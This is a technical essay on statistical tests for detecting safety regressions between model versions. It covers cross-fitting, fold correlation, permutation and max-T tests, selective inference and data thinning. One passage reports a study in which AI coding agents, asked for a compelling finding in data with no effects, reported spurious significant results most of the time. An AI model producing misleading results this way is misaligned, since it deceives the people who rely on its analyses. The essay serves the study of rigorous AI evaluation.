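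An evaluator can still use the learned directions to decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues count a gene as active if more than half of the folds give it a non-zero weight. They also average the directions over the folds and compute each gene group's share of the squared weights. In data on immune cells, they used this measure to compare the effects of switching off 50 different genes. Switching off IFNAR1, STAT1, STAT2 or TYK2 affected the same two groups of genes, which is biologically plausible because all four take part in the response to interferon. An evaluator could likewise report that 70% of the squared weight fell on medical and drug-related tags. Such a figure describes the classifier and has no error rate of its own. *HMC* (Zhang, 2025), which describes the software package, similarly offers valid tests but only "estimates" of which features contribute.

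### Do safety scores fit the assumptions?

Both applications in the paper concern gene expression, so whether the tests suit safety scores depends on how well those scores meet the paper's assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues assume two independent samples, each made up of independent observations. A paired analysis has only one sample, so it needs only the observations within that sample to be independent, but the 20 prompts from each template in the running example probably aren't.

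The one-step test also assumes that both groups have the same covariance matrix. Yes-or-no scores generally can't satisfy this when failure rates differ, because a score that equals 1 with probability q has variance q(1 − q). At the overall failure rates of 6.0% and 7.5%, New's variance is 23% larger than Old's. The projected null allows the rates to differ on individual tags, and the variances then differ too. In a two-sample design, the evaluator could define the direction from Old's responses alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest the equivalent for genes and say it may be preferable, since the control group represents the normal state. A paired analysis has only one covariance matrix, so it doesn't need this assumption.

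A more serious difficulty is that the largest eigenvalues may be too close together. Genes that rise and fall together produce a few components with much more variance than the rest, but tags may not. In the example with image and text prompts, suppose the versions disagree on 18% of each kind, which gives the standard deviation of 0.3 used above. The variance is then 0.090 along the equal-weight direction and 0.085 perpendicular to it. With 5,000 prompts, the typical angle error would be several times larger than the 0.1 radians assumed earlier. If New and Old failed equally often on both kinds of prompt, the two variances would be identical and the first component would be undefined. The estimate would then have no fixed direction to approach, so even the plug-in test would lose its guarantee under the global null.

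When tags overlap heavily, or the versions disagree much more on some tags than on others, a first component may exist. Under the global null, it depends only on which prompts the versions disagree about, not on which version failed. Using it is therefore the many-tag counterpart of picking the slice with the most disagreements, which doesn't bias the test. But it may also point to a large or erratic slice where New's and Old's extra failures cancel out.

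Finally, safety scores contain far more zeros than the simulated gene data. In the main simulation, each gene value was zero half the time, and the first component combined 20 genes, so an observation's projected value had about a one-in-a-million chance of being zero. In the running example, Old and New get the same score on 94.5% of the prompts, and each of those prompts has a projected value of zero along every direction. Yes-or-no scores can't have extreme values, which helps the bell-curve approximation, but the approximation also requires enough prompts on which the versions disagree. The simulations therefore give little evidence about how the tests perform on scores like these.

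For the medical slice, the bell-curve approximation gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, but an exact calculation that treats each of the 11 disagreements as a coin toss gives 0.065. Dividing the data makes the approximation worse. With five folds, each would contain about two medical disagreements, and in roughly 39% of random divisions at least one fold would contain none. The estimated variance for the medical direction in that fold would be zero, as if its result were certain.

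## When does dependence between folds spoil the p-value?

Each fold of a cross-fitted test helps determine what the other folds measure, so the fold results are correlated. Leaving this correlation out of the standard error, as is usual, is harmless when the learned directions converge to a common limit. But if New is a copy of Old, a direction trained to find differences between them does not converge, and the correlation can more than triple the false alarm rate.

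### Two halves that give the same answer

Suppose an evaluator splits 2,000 prompts into halves A and B, with n = 1,000 prompts in each. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume p uncorrelated features with a variance of 1 and no difference between the versions. Let D̄_A and D̄_B be the average difference vectors in the two halves. The evaluator tests half B along the direction D̄_A, which points to wherever New looked worse in half A, and tests half A along D̄_B. The two z-scores are

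z_B = √n × D̄_A′D̄_B / |D̄_A|

z_A = √n × D̄_A′D̄_B / |D̄_B|

where |D̄_A| is the length of the vector D̄_A. Each z-score follows the bell curve on its own, because its direction comes from the other half. But the numerators are identical, since D̄_A′D̄_B is the same number whichever half supplies the direction. Only the lengths differ, and with many features both are close to √(p/n). With 40 features, they typically differ by about 16%.

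The evaluator pools the results by adding the two z-scores and dividing by √2. This gives a variance of 1 if the z-scores are independent. If both equal z, the pooled score is √2 × z and its variance is 2. A one-sided 5% test then rejects whenever z exceeds 1.645/√2 = 1.16, which happens 12% of the time. A two-sided 5% test rejects 17% of the time.

We can calculate the correlation exactly. Multiply each average vector by √n, so that its p entries are independent standard normal numbers. The product z_A × z_B then equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. The squared cosine averages 1/p, so

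cross-fold correlation = (average length)² / p ≈ 1 − 1/(2p)

Using more folds doesn't help. With five folds, the direction for each fold is the average of the other four, so the total contains ten distinct products such as D̄_1′D̄_2, each appearing twice. This gives it twice the variance of a sum of 20 independent products, so the error rates are again about 12% and 17% when there are many features. Collecting more prompts doesn't help either, because the correlation doesn't depend on n.

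### Why choosing a slice does less damage

Suppose again that nothing has changed between the model versions, and that the evaluator has K slices with independent z-scores. The evaluator picks the slice with the largest z-score in half A and tests it on half B, then does the same with the halves swapped. Let M be the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal numbers.

The halves pick the same slice with probability 1/K. Each half then tests the slice that did best in that half, so both z-scores average M and their product averages M². Otherwise, each half tests a slice that lost in that half. All K z-scores together average zero, so the losers average −M/(K − 1), and the product of two such scores averages M²/(K − 1)². Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

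cross-fold correlation = M²/K + (1 − 1/K) × M²/(K − 1)² = M²/(K − 1)

For 40 slices, M is 2.16 and the correlation is 0.12. The table compares this search with the learned direction.

| Features or slices | Correlation, learned direction | Correlation, best slice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.06 |

As the search grows, the correlation between the two halves' test results strengthens for a learned direction and weakens for a slice search. A learned direction uses every feature, so the tests on both halves always use the same combination of numbers. Two slice searches seldom pick the same slice, and they do so less often as the number of slices grows.

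With 40 slices, 5% tests give false alarms only slightly too often, about 5.5% of the time for a one-sided test and 6.2% for a two-sided one. The extra errors all come from the one dataset in 40 where both halves pick the same slice. In those datasets, the pooled z-score averages about 3.1, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.001. The inflation is therefore much worse at strict cut-offs. A one-sided 1% test has an error rate of about 2.7%, and a 0.1% test about 1.1%, which is 11 times too high. Chance too often produces a tiny p-value for a slice that both halves picked, which is the result an evaluator would naturally find most impressive.

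The formula applies only to two folds. With five, the training sets overlap, so the folds agree by chance much more often.

### How much one observation may matter

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives a condition under which the usual standard error is correct. Let ℓ(X, D) be the score of a new observation X when the training data D determine the direction, and let D* be the same data with one observation replaced by a fresh one. The condition concerns the typical size of the resulting change:

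√( average of [ℓ(X, D) − ℓ(X, D*)]² ) must shrink faster than σ/√n

Here n is the number of training observations, and σ is the standard deviation across observations of each observation's score averaged over all possible training sets. If the condition holds and extreme scores are rare enough, the cross-fitted average is approximately normal for any number of folds, and its standard error is the ordinary one computed from the spread of the scores. The average is centered on the true mean difference along the directions that the folds learned, not along a single direction fixed in advance.

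The condition works because it limits the part of a score's variance that comes from the training data, which is at most n/2 times the mean squared change. If that part goes to zero, almost any training set would give a given observation the same score, so it no longer matters that each fold's data helped train the directions used on the other folds.

The learned direction from the two-half example misses the condition exactly. When the versions don't differ, the average vector has a length of about √(p/n). Replacing one observation moves it by about √(2p)/n. Scaled to length 1, the direction therefore turns by

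(√(2p)/n) / √(p/n) = √(2/n)

A new observation's score changes by about the same amount, while the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 training prompts, the change is 0.045. It shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), and the condition demands something faster. The limit on the variance from the training data is n/2 × 2/n = 1, which is all the variance there is. (Strictly, σ is zero in this example, because the direction is equally likely to point either way and the scores average out. The theorem excludes that case as well.)

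The same method is stable when there is a real difference. If the true mean vector has length 1 and there are 40 features, replacing one of 1,000 prompts turns the direction by about 0.009, and this change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. So the test is least reliable when the null hypothesis is true, and an evaluator can't tell from the method alone whether the stability condition holds.

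Choosing a slice is even less stable by this measure. Lei considers a leave-one-out search over two features, with no difference in either. Each observation is scored on the feature that looks larger in all the others. Replacing one observation switches the choice with a probability of order n^(−1/2), and a switch changes the score by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The root mean square change is therefore of order n^(−1/4). Lei gives the typical change as n^(−1/2) and calls this a narrow miss, but the miss is wider than that. In a simulation, the test statistic clearly did not follow the bell curve.

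The low correlations for slices in the table are consistent with this. Stability guarantees a small correlation, but an unstable search can also have one if its folds rarely test the same thing.

Lei's remedy is to test a weighted average of the differences on all slices, rather than pick a single slice. Each slice's weight grows exponentially with its average difference in the other folds. One observation can then shift the weights only slightly. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if New is no worse on any slice, the true value of this average is at most zero. The evaluator can therefore run a one-sided test of whether New got worse on at least one slice, although the test won't show which one.

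The weights must not be too sensitive to the data. If slice s has a weight proportional to exp(λ × its average), one observation changes the exponent by about λ/n, so λ has to grow more slowly than √n. Chance differences between slices are of order 1/√n, so they then hardly affect the weights in a large dataset. When nothing has changed between the model versions, the method therefore gives all slices nearly equal weight.

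Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, also rely on this kind of condition in a cross-validated test of whether simple models can predict as well as complex ones. They note that methods such as nearest neighbours and stochastic gradient descent can satisfy it with suitable settings. But their test uses the difference between two models' errors, and Lei warns that this difference can have a very small standard deviation when the models are similar, which makes the condition harder to meet. Cecil and Mentch found too many false alarms with random forests when the signal was weak. They also found them with a single split, so correlation between folds can't be the whole explanation.

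### Correcting the standard error

An evaluator can estimate the correlation between folds instead of requiring it to vanish. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (Fava, 2026) proves that a two-fold cross-fitted average can be approximately normal even when the correlation ρ between its folds does not go to zero. Earlier theorems of this kind required ρ to go to zero. When each score is scaled to have variance 1, the total has variance 1 + ρ instead of 1.

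Fava requires less stability than Lei. For scores that can't exceed a fixed size, the typical change from replacing one observation must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) in Fava and faster than n^(−1/2) in Lei. But Fava adds a condition called locality. With all other observations fixed, changing observation i directly changes its own fold's score. It also changes the model trained on that fold, and therefore the other fold's score. Let r_i be the covariance of these two effects, scaled so that r_i averages ρ. Locality requires the values of r_i for different observations to become uncorrelated as the data grow.

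This is plausible for a flexible method such as a random forest, where a training observation mainly affects predictions for similar observations, so two dissimilar observations affect predictions in different parts of the other fold. In a model with few parameters, every training observation affects predictions through the same parameters, so the values of r_i can rise and fall together and the total may not be normally distributed.

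In the two-half example, r_i is close to |D̄_B|/|D̄_A| for every observation in half A. With 100 features, this ratio stays near 1, so correcting the variance to 1 + ρ ≈ 2 gives nearly the right cut-off. With three features, the ratio varies a lot and all the observations share it, so the correction is unreliable.

To estimate ρ, Fava trains many extra models on parts of the data:

1. Keep the two folds as they are, and draw a random half of each.
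2. Train one model on each random half.
3. Score each model on the whole of the other fold. Add up its scores on the half that trained the other model, subtract its scores on the unused half, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores and the square root of the number of observations in a half.
4. Multiply the two results, repeat with new random halves, and average the products.

The subtraction removes the model's true average score, so each result is zero on average. Only the halves used for training can make the two results correlated, so the average of their product estimates ρ. These models are trained on half as much data as the real ones, so the proof assumes that ρ approaches a limit as the amount of data grows.

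Fava tested the method on simulated data with five explanatory variables that were unrelated to the average outcome. One application regresses the outcomes on a model's predictions and tests whether the slope is zero. The other compares a trained model's error with that of a constant prediction. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value in the simulations with normally distributed noise.

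| Model and sample size | Slope, uncorrected | Slope, corrected | Error comparison, uncorrected | Error comparison, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 1,000 | 84.5% | 94.1% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| Random forest, 2,000 | 86.9% | 95.7% | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Neural network, 1,000 | 90.4% | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| Neural network, 2,000 | 91.1% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

With skewed noise, coverage was 88.0% to 92.8% without the correction and 94.3% to 95.8% with it.

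The true slope was zero, so 84.5% coverage means a false alarm rate of 15.5%, which implies a ρ of about 0.9. Two perfectly correlated halves would give a rate of 17%. The two-half example is therefore fairly realistic, since an ordinary random forest does almost as badly.

An evaluator could also use the slope test to compare two versions. They could train a forest on one half of the prompts to predict the score difference d_i from a prompt's tags, then test whether its predictions match the differences in the other half. A positive slope would show that the difference between New and Old varies with the kind of prompt. We can't tell from Fava's simulations how well the correction would work here, because most score differences are exactly zero and there may be far more than five tags.

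The correction is unlikely to make the p-value valid after a search for the best slice. Replacing one observation changes the score by about n^(−1/4), which is just too large to meet even Fava's weaker stability condition. With 40 slices, using a variance of 1.12 instead of 1 would lower the error rate of a one-sided 1% test only from 2.7% to about 2.5%. The problem comes from the rare datasets in which both halves pick the same slice, and a slightly larger standard error doesn't fix it.

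Fava also extends the theorem to more folds. With F folds, the variance is 1 + (F − 1)ρ, so even a small correlation matters. In the five-fold version of the learned-direction example, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the variance.

### A classifier test with shared inputs

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* uses Lei's theorem for a cross-fitted two-sample test of whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match reality. Each input X comes with its real label Y, and the researchers draw a second label Y′ from the classifier's probabilities for X. The two samples, (X, Y) and (X, Y′), therefore share their inputs, and each observation is a triplet (X, Y, Y′).

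For each fold, the test trains a distinguisher on the other folds to tell real examples from generated ones. Within the fold, it then compares every real example with every generated one and calculates T, the share of pairs in which the distinguisher scores the generated one higher. T estimates the distinguisher's AUC.

No classifier is perfect, so the test allows a tolerance δ. Its null hypothesis is that even the best possible distinguisher would achieve a share of less than 0.5 + δ. A learned distinguisher can't do better than the best one, so the test can reject the null hypothesis when

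(T − 0.5 − δ) / SE > 1.645

An evaluator who doesn't want to fix δ in advance can report T − 0.5 − 1.645 × SE, which is a 95% lower bound on how far apart the samples are.

The stability condition is stricter than Lei's because a tiny change in two scores can reverse their rank order. The distinguisher's scores must therefore be stable enough that large changes are very rare, and they mustn't cluster around a single value.

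A version comparison has the same structure. The prompt replaces the input, Old's safety score replaces the real label, and New's score replaces the generated label. The paper proves its result for a classifier and real labels, so applying it to model versions is an inference. That inference seems quite direct for safe/unsafe scores, because the test requires only samples from the classifier, and New can supply them. It is less certain for complete written responses, which aren't labels from a fixed list.

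The tolerance may matter more here than it does for a classifier. Nobody expects a classifier to be perfect, but two versions of a model can be identical. When they are, a typical distinguisher's scores all approach 0.5 as the data grow, which violates the paper's assumptions. In the worst case, the folds would be as strongly correlated as in the two-half example, and the false alarm rate would be 12% at δ = 0. If T has a nominal standard error of 0.009, which is about right for 2,000 pairs of unrelated scores, a tolerance of 0.02 would reduce that rate to about 0.3%, even with the variance doubled.

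But a tolerance of 0.02 is large for a safety evaluation. The paper shows that the separation is at most half the total variation distance. For yes-or-no scores, that distance is the average absolute change in a prompt's failure probability. If New's failure probability were 1.5 percentage points higher on every prompt, the separation would be at most 0.0075, which is below the tolerance, so the test would treat the update as no change.

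### Testing in one direction only

Kim and Ramdas (2020), in *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, avoid the correlation by not swapping the halves. They learn the direction D̄_A from half A, project half B onto it, and divide the average projection by its standard error. This gives a single statistic, z_B, which follows the bell curve however many features there are.

In the two-half example, this test loses no information compared with two-fold cross-fitting, because z_A only repeats z_B. Fava's correction would give nearly the same test, since it divides the pooled score of √2 × z by √2.

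Kim and Ramdas's one-direction test has less power than the full U-statistic, which averages the products D_i′D_j over all pairs of different observations. Their test uses only pairs with one member in each half, about half of the total, so its estimate has twice the variance. When there are many features and the signal is weak, it needs √2 times as many observations for the same power, or about 41% more. Where the full U-statistic has 80% power, the one-direction test has about 55%. Five-fold cross-fitting would recover some of the lost power, reaching about 72%, but only with a standard error that accounts for the repeated products.

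The distribution of the full U-statistic depends on the number of features and how they vary together. It approaches the bell curve only when there are many features and none dominates. With a single feature, the bell curve's 1% cut-off gives a false alarm rate of 3.8%. Kim and Ramdas point out that an evaluator with 100 observations of 20 features has no obvious way to decide which approximation applies, a decision their test doesn't require.

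Kim and Ramdas also describe a version that picks the feature with the largest average difference in one half of the data and tests it on the other. For slices, this is the same as a single held-out split. They prove that this test can detect a change somewhat larger than √(log p / n), and that no valid test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Going from 40 tags to 1,600 therefore increases the smallest detectable change by about 40%.

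An evaluator who wants to use both directions of the split can run the two tests separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, with a cut-off of 0.025 for each. This is valid whatever the correlation between the halves, and Kim and Ramdas do it for confidence regions. In a slice search, running both tests gives the evaluator two chances to find a change. With a direction learned from many features, the second test nearly always agrees with the first, so running both only makes the cut-off stricter.

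The accuracy of the bell-curve approximation still depends on the number of informative prompts, though it may not depend on the number of features. Its error is at most a constant times L/√n, where n is the number of test prompts and L is large when most projected values are zero and a few are not. In the running example, Old and New disagree on 5.5% of prompts, so for the overall difference L is at least 4.3, and L/√n is at least about 0.13 with 1,000 test prompts. For the medical slice, L is at least 13.5 and the ratio is at least about 0.43, which is too large for the bound to be of much use.

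Some methods test each observation using only a direction learned from earlier observations. Fava notes that these methods also avoid the problem but learn the direction from less data than cross-fitting does.

### What an anchor does to the correlation

The anchored test of Zhang and colleagues keeps all the folds and instead tries to ensure that they don't learn from noise. Suppose the direction for each half is a fixed anchor of length 1 plus a learned part of length c. If the learned part is pure noise spread over many features, the arithmetic from the two-half example gives

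cross-fold correlation ≈ c² / (1 + c²)

The anchor contributes nothing to the correlation, because it applies the same fixed weights to two separate sets of prompts. With c = 0.1, the correlation is 0.01, which is harmless. But if noise pushes the learned part just over the threshold for inclusion, so that it is 2.7 times as long as the anchor, the correlation is about 0.88. When New and Old really differ, the learned part is mostly signal, so it is stable and including it does no harm.

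An evaluator can anchor a slice search to the overall difference in failure rate by testing "all prompts" in each half of the data unless the best slice in the other half has a z-score above 3. If nothing has changed, at least one of 40 independent slices exceeds that threshold about 5% of the time. The chance that both halves exceed it with the same best slice is about 1 in 14,000, compared with a 1 in 40 chance of selecting the same slice in both halves without the anchor. The anchor also reduces the power to detect moderate changes. If New got worse on one slice but its z-score in the training half is only 2.5, the evaluator tests only the overall difference, where the change may be too diluted to detect.

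## Can all the data be used for both steps?

Sample splitting and cross-fitting keep the scores used to choose a slice separate from the scores used to test it. An evaluator can also search and test on all 2,000 prompts if the p-value accounts for the search. Several methods do this, but many support only the claim that something changed, and others need a description of the search that a complicated slice finder doesn't provide.

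### Shuffling the labels and searching again

Whole-procedure permutation measures how good a slice the search finds when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the search and record the z-score of the best slice.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin and swap the labels "Old" and "New" if it lands heads.
3. Run the entire search again on the relabelled data and record its best z-score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.

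The p-value is one plus the number of relabelled searches that did at least as well as the real one, all divided by 1,000. Swapping the labels changes the sign of d_i, so in the running example only the 110 prompts on which Old and New disagree matter, and each shuffle amounts to 110 coin tosses.

If both versions respond to every prompt with the same probabilities, the relabelled data are exactly as likely as the real data. The real search's result is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000, so it lands in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. This is true for any sample size and any search, as long as the evaluator reruns the whole search for each relabelling. If the search uses the responses as well as the scores, the evaluator has to swap whole responses.

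Pengfei Wang (2026) proves this for paired data in *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* and warns that the differences must be symmetric around zero; equal averages are not enough. With one yes-or-no score per version, the two conditions are nearly the same. The difference d_i can only be −1, 0 or 1, so an average of zero means that −1 and 1 are equally likely. If the prompts are independent draws and the search uses only tags and scores, the test is exact whenever New and Old fail equally often on every combination of tags.

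A small p-value shows that something changed, but it does not by itself show that the change is in the slice the search reported. Suppose a search tests the 40 tags and goes on to combinations of three tags only if some tag has a z-score above 3.5. On shuffled data, it reaches the combinations about 1 time in 100. If New really got worse on Spanish prompts, the search will reach them and may report "medical, role-play, English" because it is the most extreme of thousands. The p-value will be about 0.01 even if nothing changed on those prompts.

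*Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) traces the use of this kind of test on subgroups to a 2011 paper by Duivesteijn and Knobbe. It also cites a later warning that the resulting p-values can't remove all false discoveries, because some random subsets will always show large effects. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) reruns its scan for unfairly treated groups on every simulated dataset, which multiplies the running time by the number of datasets. The test also can't be used with searches that nobody can repeat, such as a person reading transcripts.

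### Max-T for a fixed list

If the list of slices is fixed, the evaluator can use the same shuffles to make claims about individual slices. In each shuffle, the evaluator computes all 40 z-scores and keeps the largest. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these maxima, and the evaluator reports every slice whose real z-score exceeds it. Statisticians call this method max-T. A real change on Spanish prompts doesn't make the threshold too low for the unchanged slices, because the largest of all 40 shuffled z-scores is never smaller than the largest among the unchanged slices.

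For the medical slice, a suitable z-score is (9 − 2)/√11, or 2.11. Eleven fair coin tosses produce at least nine heads 3.3% of the time. If all 40 slices were independent and had 11 disagreements each, at least one would score at least as high as the medical slice in 74% of shuffles. The bell curve gave 46%, which was too low because it is inaccurate for so few disagreements.

Max-T is usually less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The z-scores for overlapping tags rise and fall together in the shuffles, which lowers the threshold. Also, a slice with k disagreements can't have a z-score above √k, so a slice with four disagreements never pushes the threshold above 2, although Bonferroni counts it as a full test. *More Power by Using Fewer Permutations* (2023) reports that a small, carefully chosen set of shuffles can give max-T more power than a random set.

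*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used a test of this kind on 13 models and six measures, with three replicates per model. The largest of the 78 changes was 22.2 percentage points, but its max-T p-value was 0.25. Testing that change alone could not have given a smaller p-value, because three replicates allow only eight combinations of signs, which makes 0.25 the smallest possible two-sided p-value. Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS with max-T in a controlled experiment, in which max-T confirmed three patterns and JANUS confirmed six.

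### Covering every slice at once

An evaluator can instead compute confidence intervals that are all correct at the same time with 95% probability. This guarantee covers whichever slice the evaluator picks. A Bonferroni correction over a declared list produces such intervals, provided the list includes everything the evaluator might have reported.

With 40 independent slices, one-sided bounds need a margin of about 3.0 standard errors, instead of the 1.6 that would be enough if the evaluator had named one slice in advance. With the wider margin, the lower bound for the medical slice's 7-point increase would be −2.8 points instead of 1.7.

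*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) produces lower bounds that hold simultaneously for every group in a collection. It uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure how much the groups' estimates vary together. The proof requires bounded scores, so it covers yes-or-no scores and should also cover the differences between them. Because very small groups cause problems, the method replaces part of each group's estimated variance with a value common to all groups.

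The collection can even include every direction. *Two-Sample Distribution Tests in High Dimensions via Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and Bootstrapping* (Hu and Lin) uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move the values of one sample to match the distribution of the other. It finds the direction along which the projected samples are farthest apart by this measure, and uses the bootstrap to estimate how large that distance gets by chance. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The same calculation gives simultaneous intervals for chosen sets of features, so after a rejection, one can identify which features differ without further tests.

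For a single yes-or-no score, the Wasserstein distance is just the absolute difference in failure rates, so this test would mainly be useful for richer measurements such as severity scores or embeddings. It also assumes two independent samples, which a paired design doesn't provide. Hu and Lin (2026) acknowledge in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* that their earlier test can have fairly low power and needs a lot of computation. Their newer test learns the directions on half of the data and tests them on the other half.

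Covering more possibilities reduces power. For 40 uncorrelated tags, the cut-off is about 3.0 if the evaluator wants to report only single tags, and about 7.5 if they want to report any weighted combination of tags.

### Directions that ignore the scores

A test needs no correction if the direction comes from a random number generator. In *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011) multiply each observation's features by a random matrix to get a smaller set of new features. They then apply Hotelling's test, which compares two mean vectors while allowing for correlation between the features. They reduce the number of features first because Hotelling's test doesn't work when there are more features than observations. They recommend about half as many new features as observations.

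The p-value is exact for normally distributed data, whatever matrix the generator draws. The test is valid for the global null, because a random projection of a real difference is almost never exactly zero. But it can't identify which slice differs, because each new feature is a random mix of all the tags.

Power depends on how much of the difference the projection preserves. If New and Old differ by 5 standard errors along the best direction in 40 dimensions, a single random direction typically shows a difference of only 0.8. Using many directions recovers part of the loss, and Lopes and colleagues show that their test can have more power than tests that ignore correlation when the features are strongly correlated. With 40 tags and 2,000 prompts, an evaluator can apply Hotelling's test to the tags directly. Random projection would make more sense for a few hundred prompts with thousands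 of embedding features. The evaluator must use the first matrix drawn, because redrawing until the result is significant is another form of double dipping.

### Conditioning on the choice

Selective inference compares the chosen slice only with datasets in which the search would have made the same choice. Suppose the search picks the largest of 40 independent z-scores, and the medical slice wins with 2.16. If the runner-up has a z-score of 1.9, the search would have picked "medical" whenever its z-score exceeded 1.9. The p-value is then

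P(Z ≥ 2.16) / P(Z ≥ 1.9) = 0.0154 / 0.0287 = 0.54

If the runner-up had only 0.5, the p-value would be 0.05. The search would have reported almost any slice that came first, so a narrow lead over the runner-up is weak evidence.

This calculation requires an exact description of when the search picks the slice. Nobody can write such a description for a slice finder that adds conditions, discards candidates and asks a language model for ideas. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) therefore estimates the probability of the choice by perturbing the data and rerunning the search. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) reruns the search on bootstrapped data, but assumes that a few summary numbers determine the choice. For clinical trials with a fixed list of patient groups, *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) perturbs all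 the estimated effects together and reapplies the selection rule each time. It then reports an estimate and an interval corrected for the selection.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents that analyse data and choose what to report. When they asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but this didn't fix the problem, because they had also chosen the list of tests after seeing the data.

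Their correction starts from the agent's reported p-value, u:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final analysis code on each one.
2. Sort the subsamples into those with a p-value of at most u and the rest.
3. Rerun the agent from the beginning on some subsamples of each kind, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Call these shares a₁ and a₀.
4. Report u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

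Suppose an agent reports the medical slice with p = 0.03. When the agent is rerun on subsamples of the data, it chooses that slice in 80% of the subsamples where the slice looks significant and in 10% of the others. The corrected p-value is (0.03 × 0.8)/(0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1), or about 0.20. If the agent chose the slice equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

In simulations, the correction brought the false alarm rates close to 5%. It works whatever the agent does, but it assumes that the agent's choices stabilize as the data grow and that the subsamples are a small part of the data. These assumptions are hard to meet when failures are rare. A subsample of 200 prompts would contain about 10 medical prompts and one disagreement, so the agent would see data very different from the full dataset. The subsamples also come from the same dataset that led to the choice,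 and Gunsilius and colleagues bound the distortion this causes. For subsamples of one-tenth and a slice that the agent picks 30% of the time, the bound still allows an error of 25 percentage points in the estimated probabilities. Rerunning an agent is also slow. In some of their experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

### Dividing the information in each score

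Data thinning splits each observation into two independent parts, so that the evaluator can search one part for failure slices and test them on the other. If the observation is a Poisson count, the evaluator can toss a coin for each counted event to assign it to one of two piles. The counts in the two piles are independent, and each has a mean proportional to the original mean. For a normal variable with known variance, *Data fission* (2021) adds random noise to make one part and subtracts a rescaled version of the same noise to make the other. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends the method to other distributions.

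*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that a yes-or-no score can't be divided this way. Parts that add up to the score can't work because the score has only two possible values, and the sum of two independent parts that each vary has at least three.

*Data fission* offers a weaker method for such scores. The evaluator flips each score with a known probability, searches the noisy copy, and then tests the original scores given that copy. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) prefers independent parts where they exist but accepts that dependent ones are sometimes needed. When failures are rare, false failures can outnumber real ones in the noisy copy. If the failure rate is 6% and the evaluator flips 20% of the scores, 24% of the prompts appear to fail, and four in five of those failures are false. The test also depends on each prompt's own failure probability,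 which is unknown.

The method works better if the evaluator randomly flips only the directions of the disagreements. Under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, each of the 110 disagreements is equally likely to be New's failure or Old's. So after the evaluator flips each direction with probability 0.2, a disagreement marked "New" in the noisy copy is really New's failure 80% of the time. If New has more failures in the chosen slice than this predicts, the excess is evidence that New got worse. For small changes, the noisy copy contains 36% of the information and leaves 64% for the test, so this is much like splitting the data 36/64, except that every prompt is used in both steps.

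An evaluator could also apply the normal version to the 40 tag averages, which are roughly normal in large samples. This works only if the search uses nothing but those averages, and the evaluator has to estimate their covariance. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) lists the need to know such a scale parameter among the obstacles.

*Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a method that reveals the data one region at a time. The analyst begins with a region of interest that covers all the data and repeatedly shrinks it, using only results from outside the region. For example, the analyst might first remove the French prompts and look at their scores. If New did worse mainly on French medical prompts, the analyst could then keep only the medical prompts among the rest. Nobody has seen the scores of these remaining prompts,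 so they are as good as a fresh sample from that slice. The analyst can test the region at any stage, but each test uses up part of the permitted 5% error.

Unlike most methods here, chiseling supports a claim about the named slice and doesn't need a description of the search. For yes-or-no outcomes, the test is exact if the observations are independent draws from one population. Score differences can take three values, but when New and Old disagree, there are only two possible outcomes, since exactly one of them failed. In simulations and a reanalysis of a survey experiment, Cheng and colleagues found better subgroups with chiseling than with existing methods that have comparable guarantees.

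### Repeating the split

The p-value from a single split depends partly on the luck of the split, which *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) calls a "p-value lottery". Merging the p-values from many splits, for example by doubling their median, reduces this dependence. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) justifies doubling the median with an argument that holds however strongly the p-values depend on one another. For twice the median to be at most 0.05, at least half of the p-values must be at most 0.025. Under the null hypothesis, the expected share of such p-values is at most 2.5%. A share that averages at most 2.5% can reach 50% in at most one dataset in 20, so the false positive rate is at most 5%.

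Doubling the average of the p-values from random splits also gives a valid p-value. These p-values are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that exchangeability doesn't allow a factor smaller than 2 if the combining rule treats all the p-values alike.

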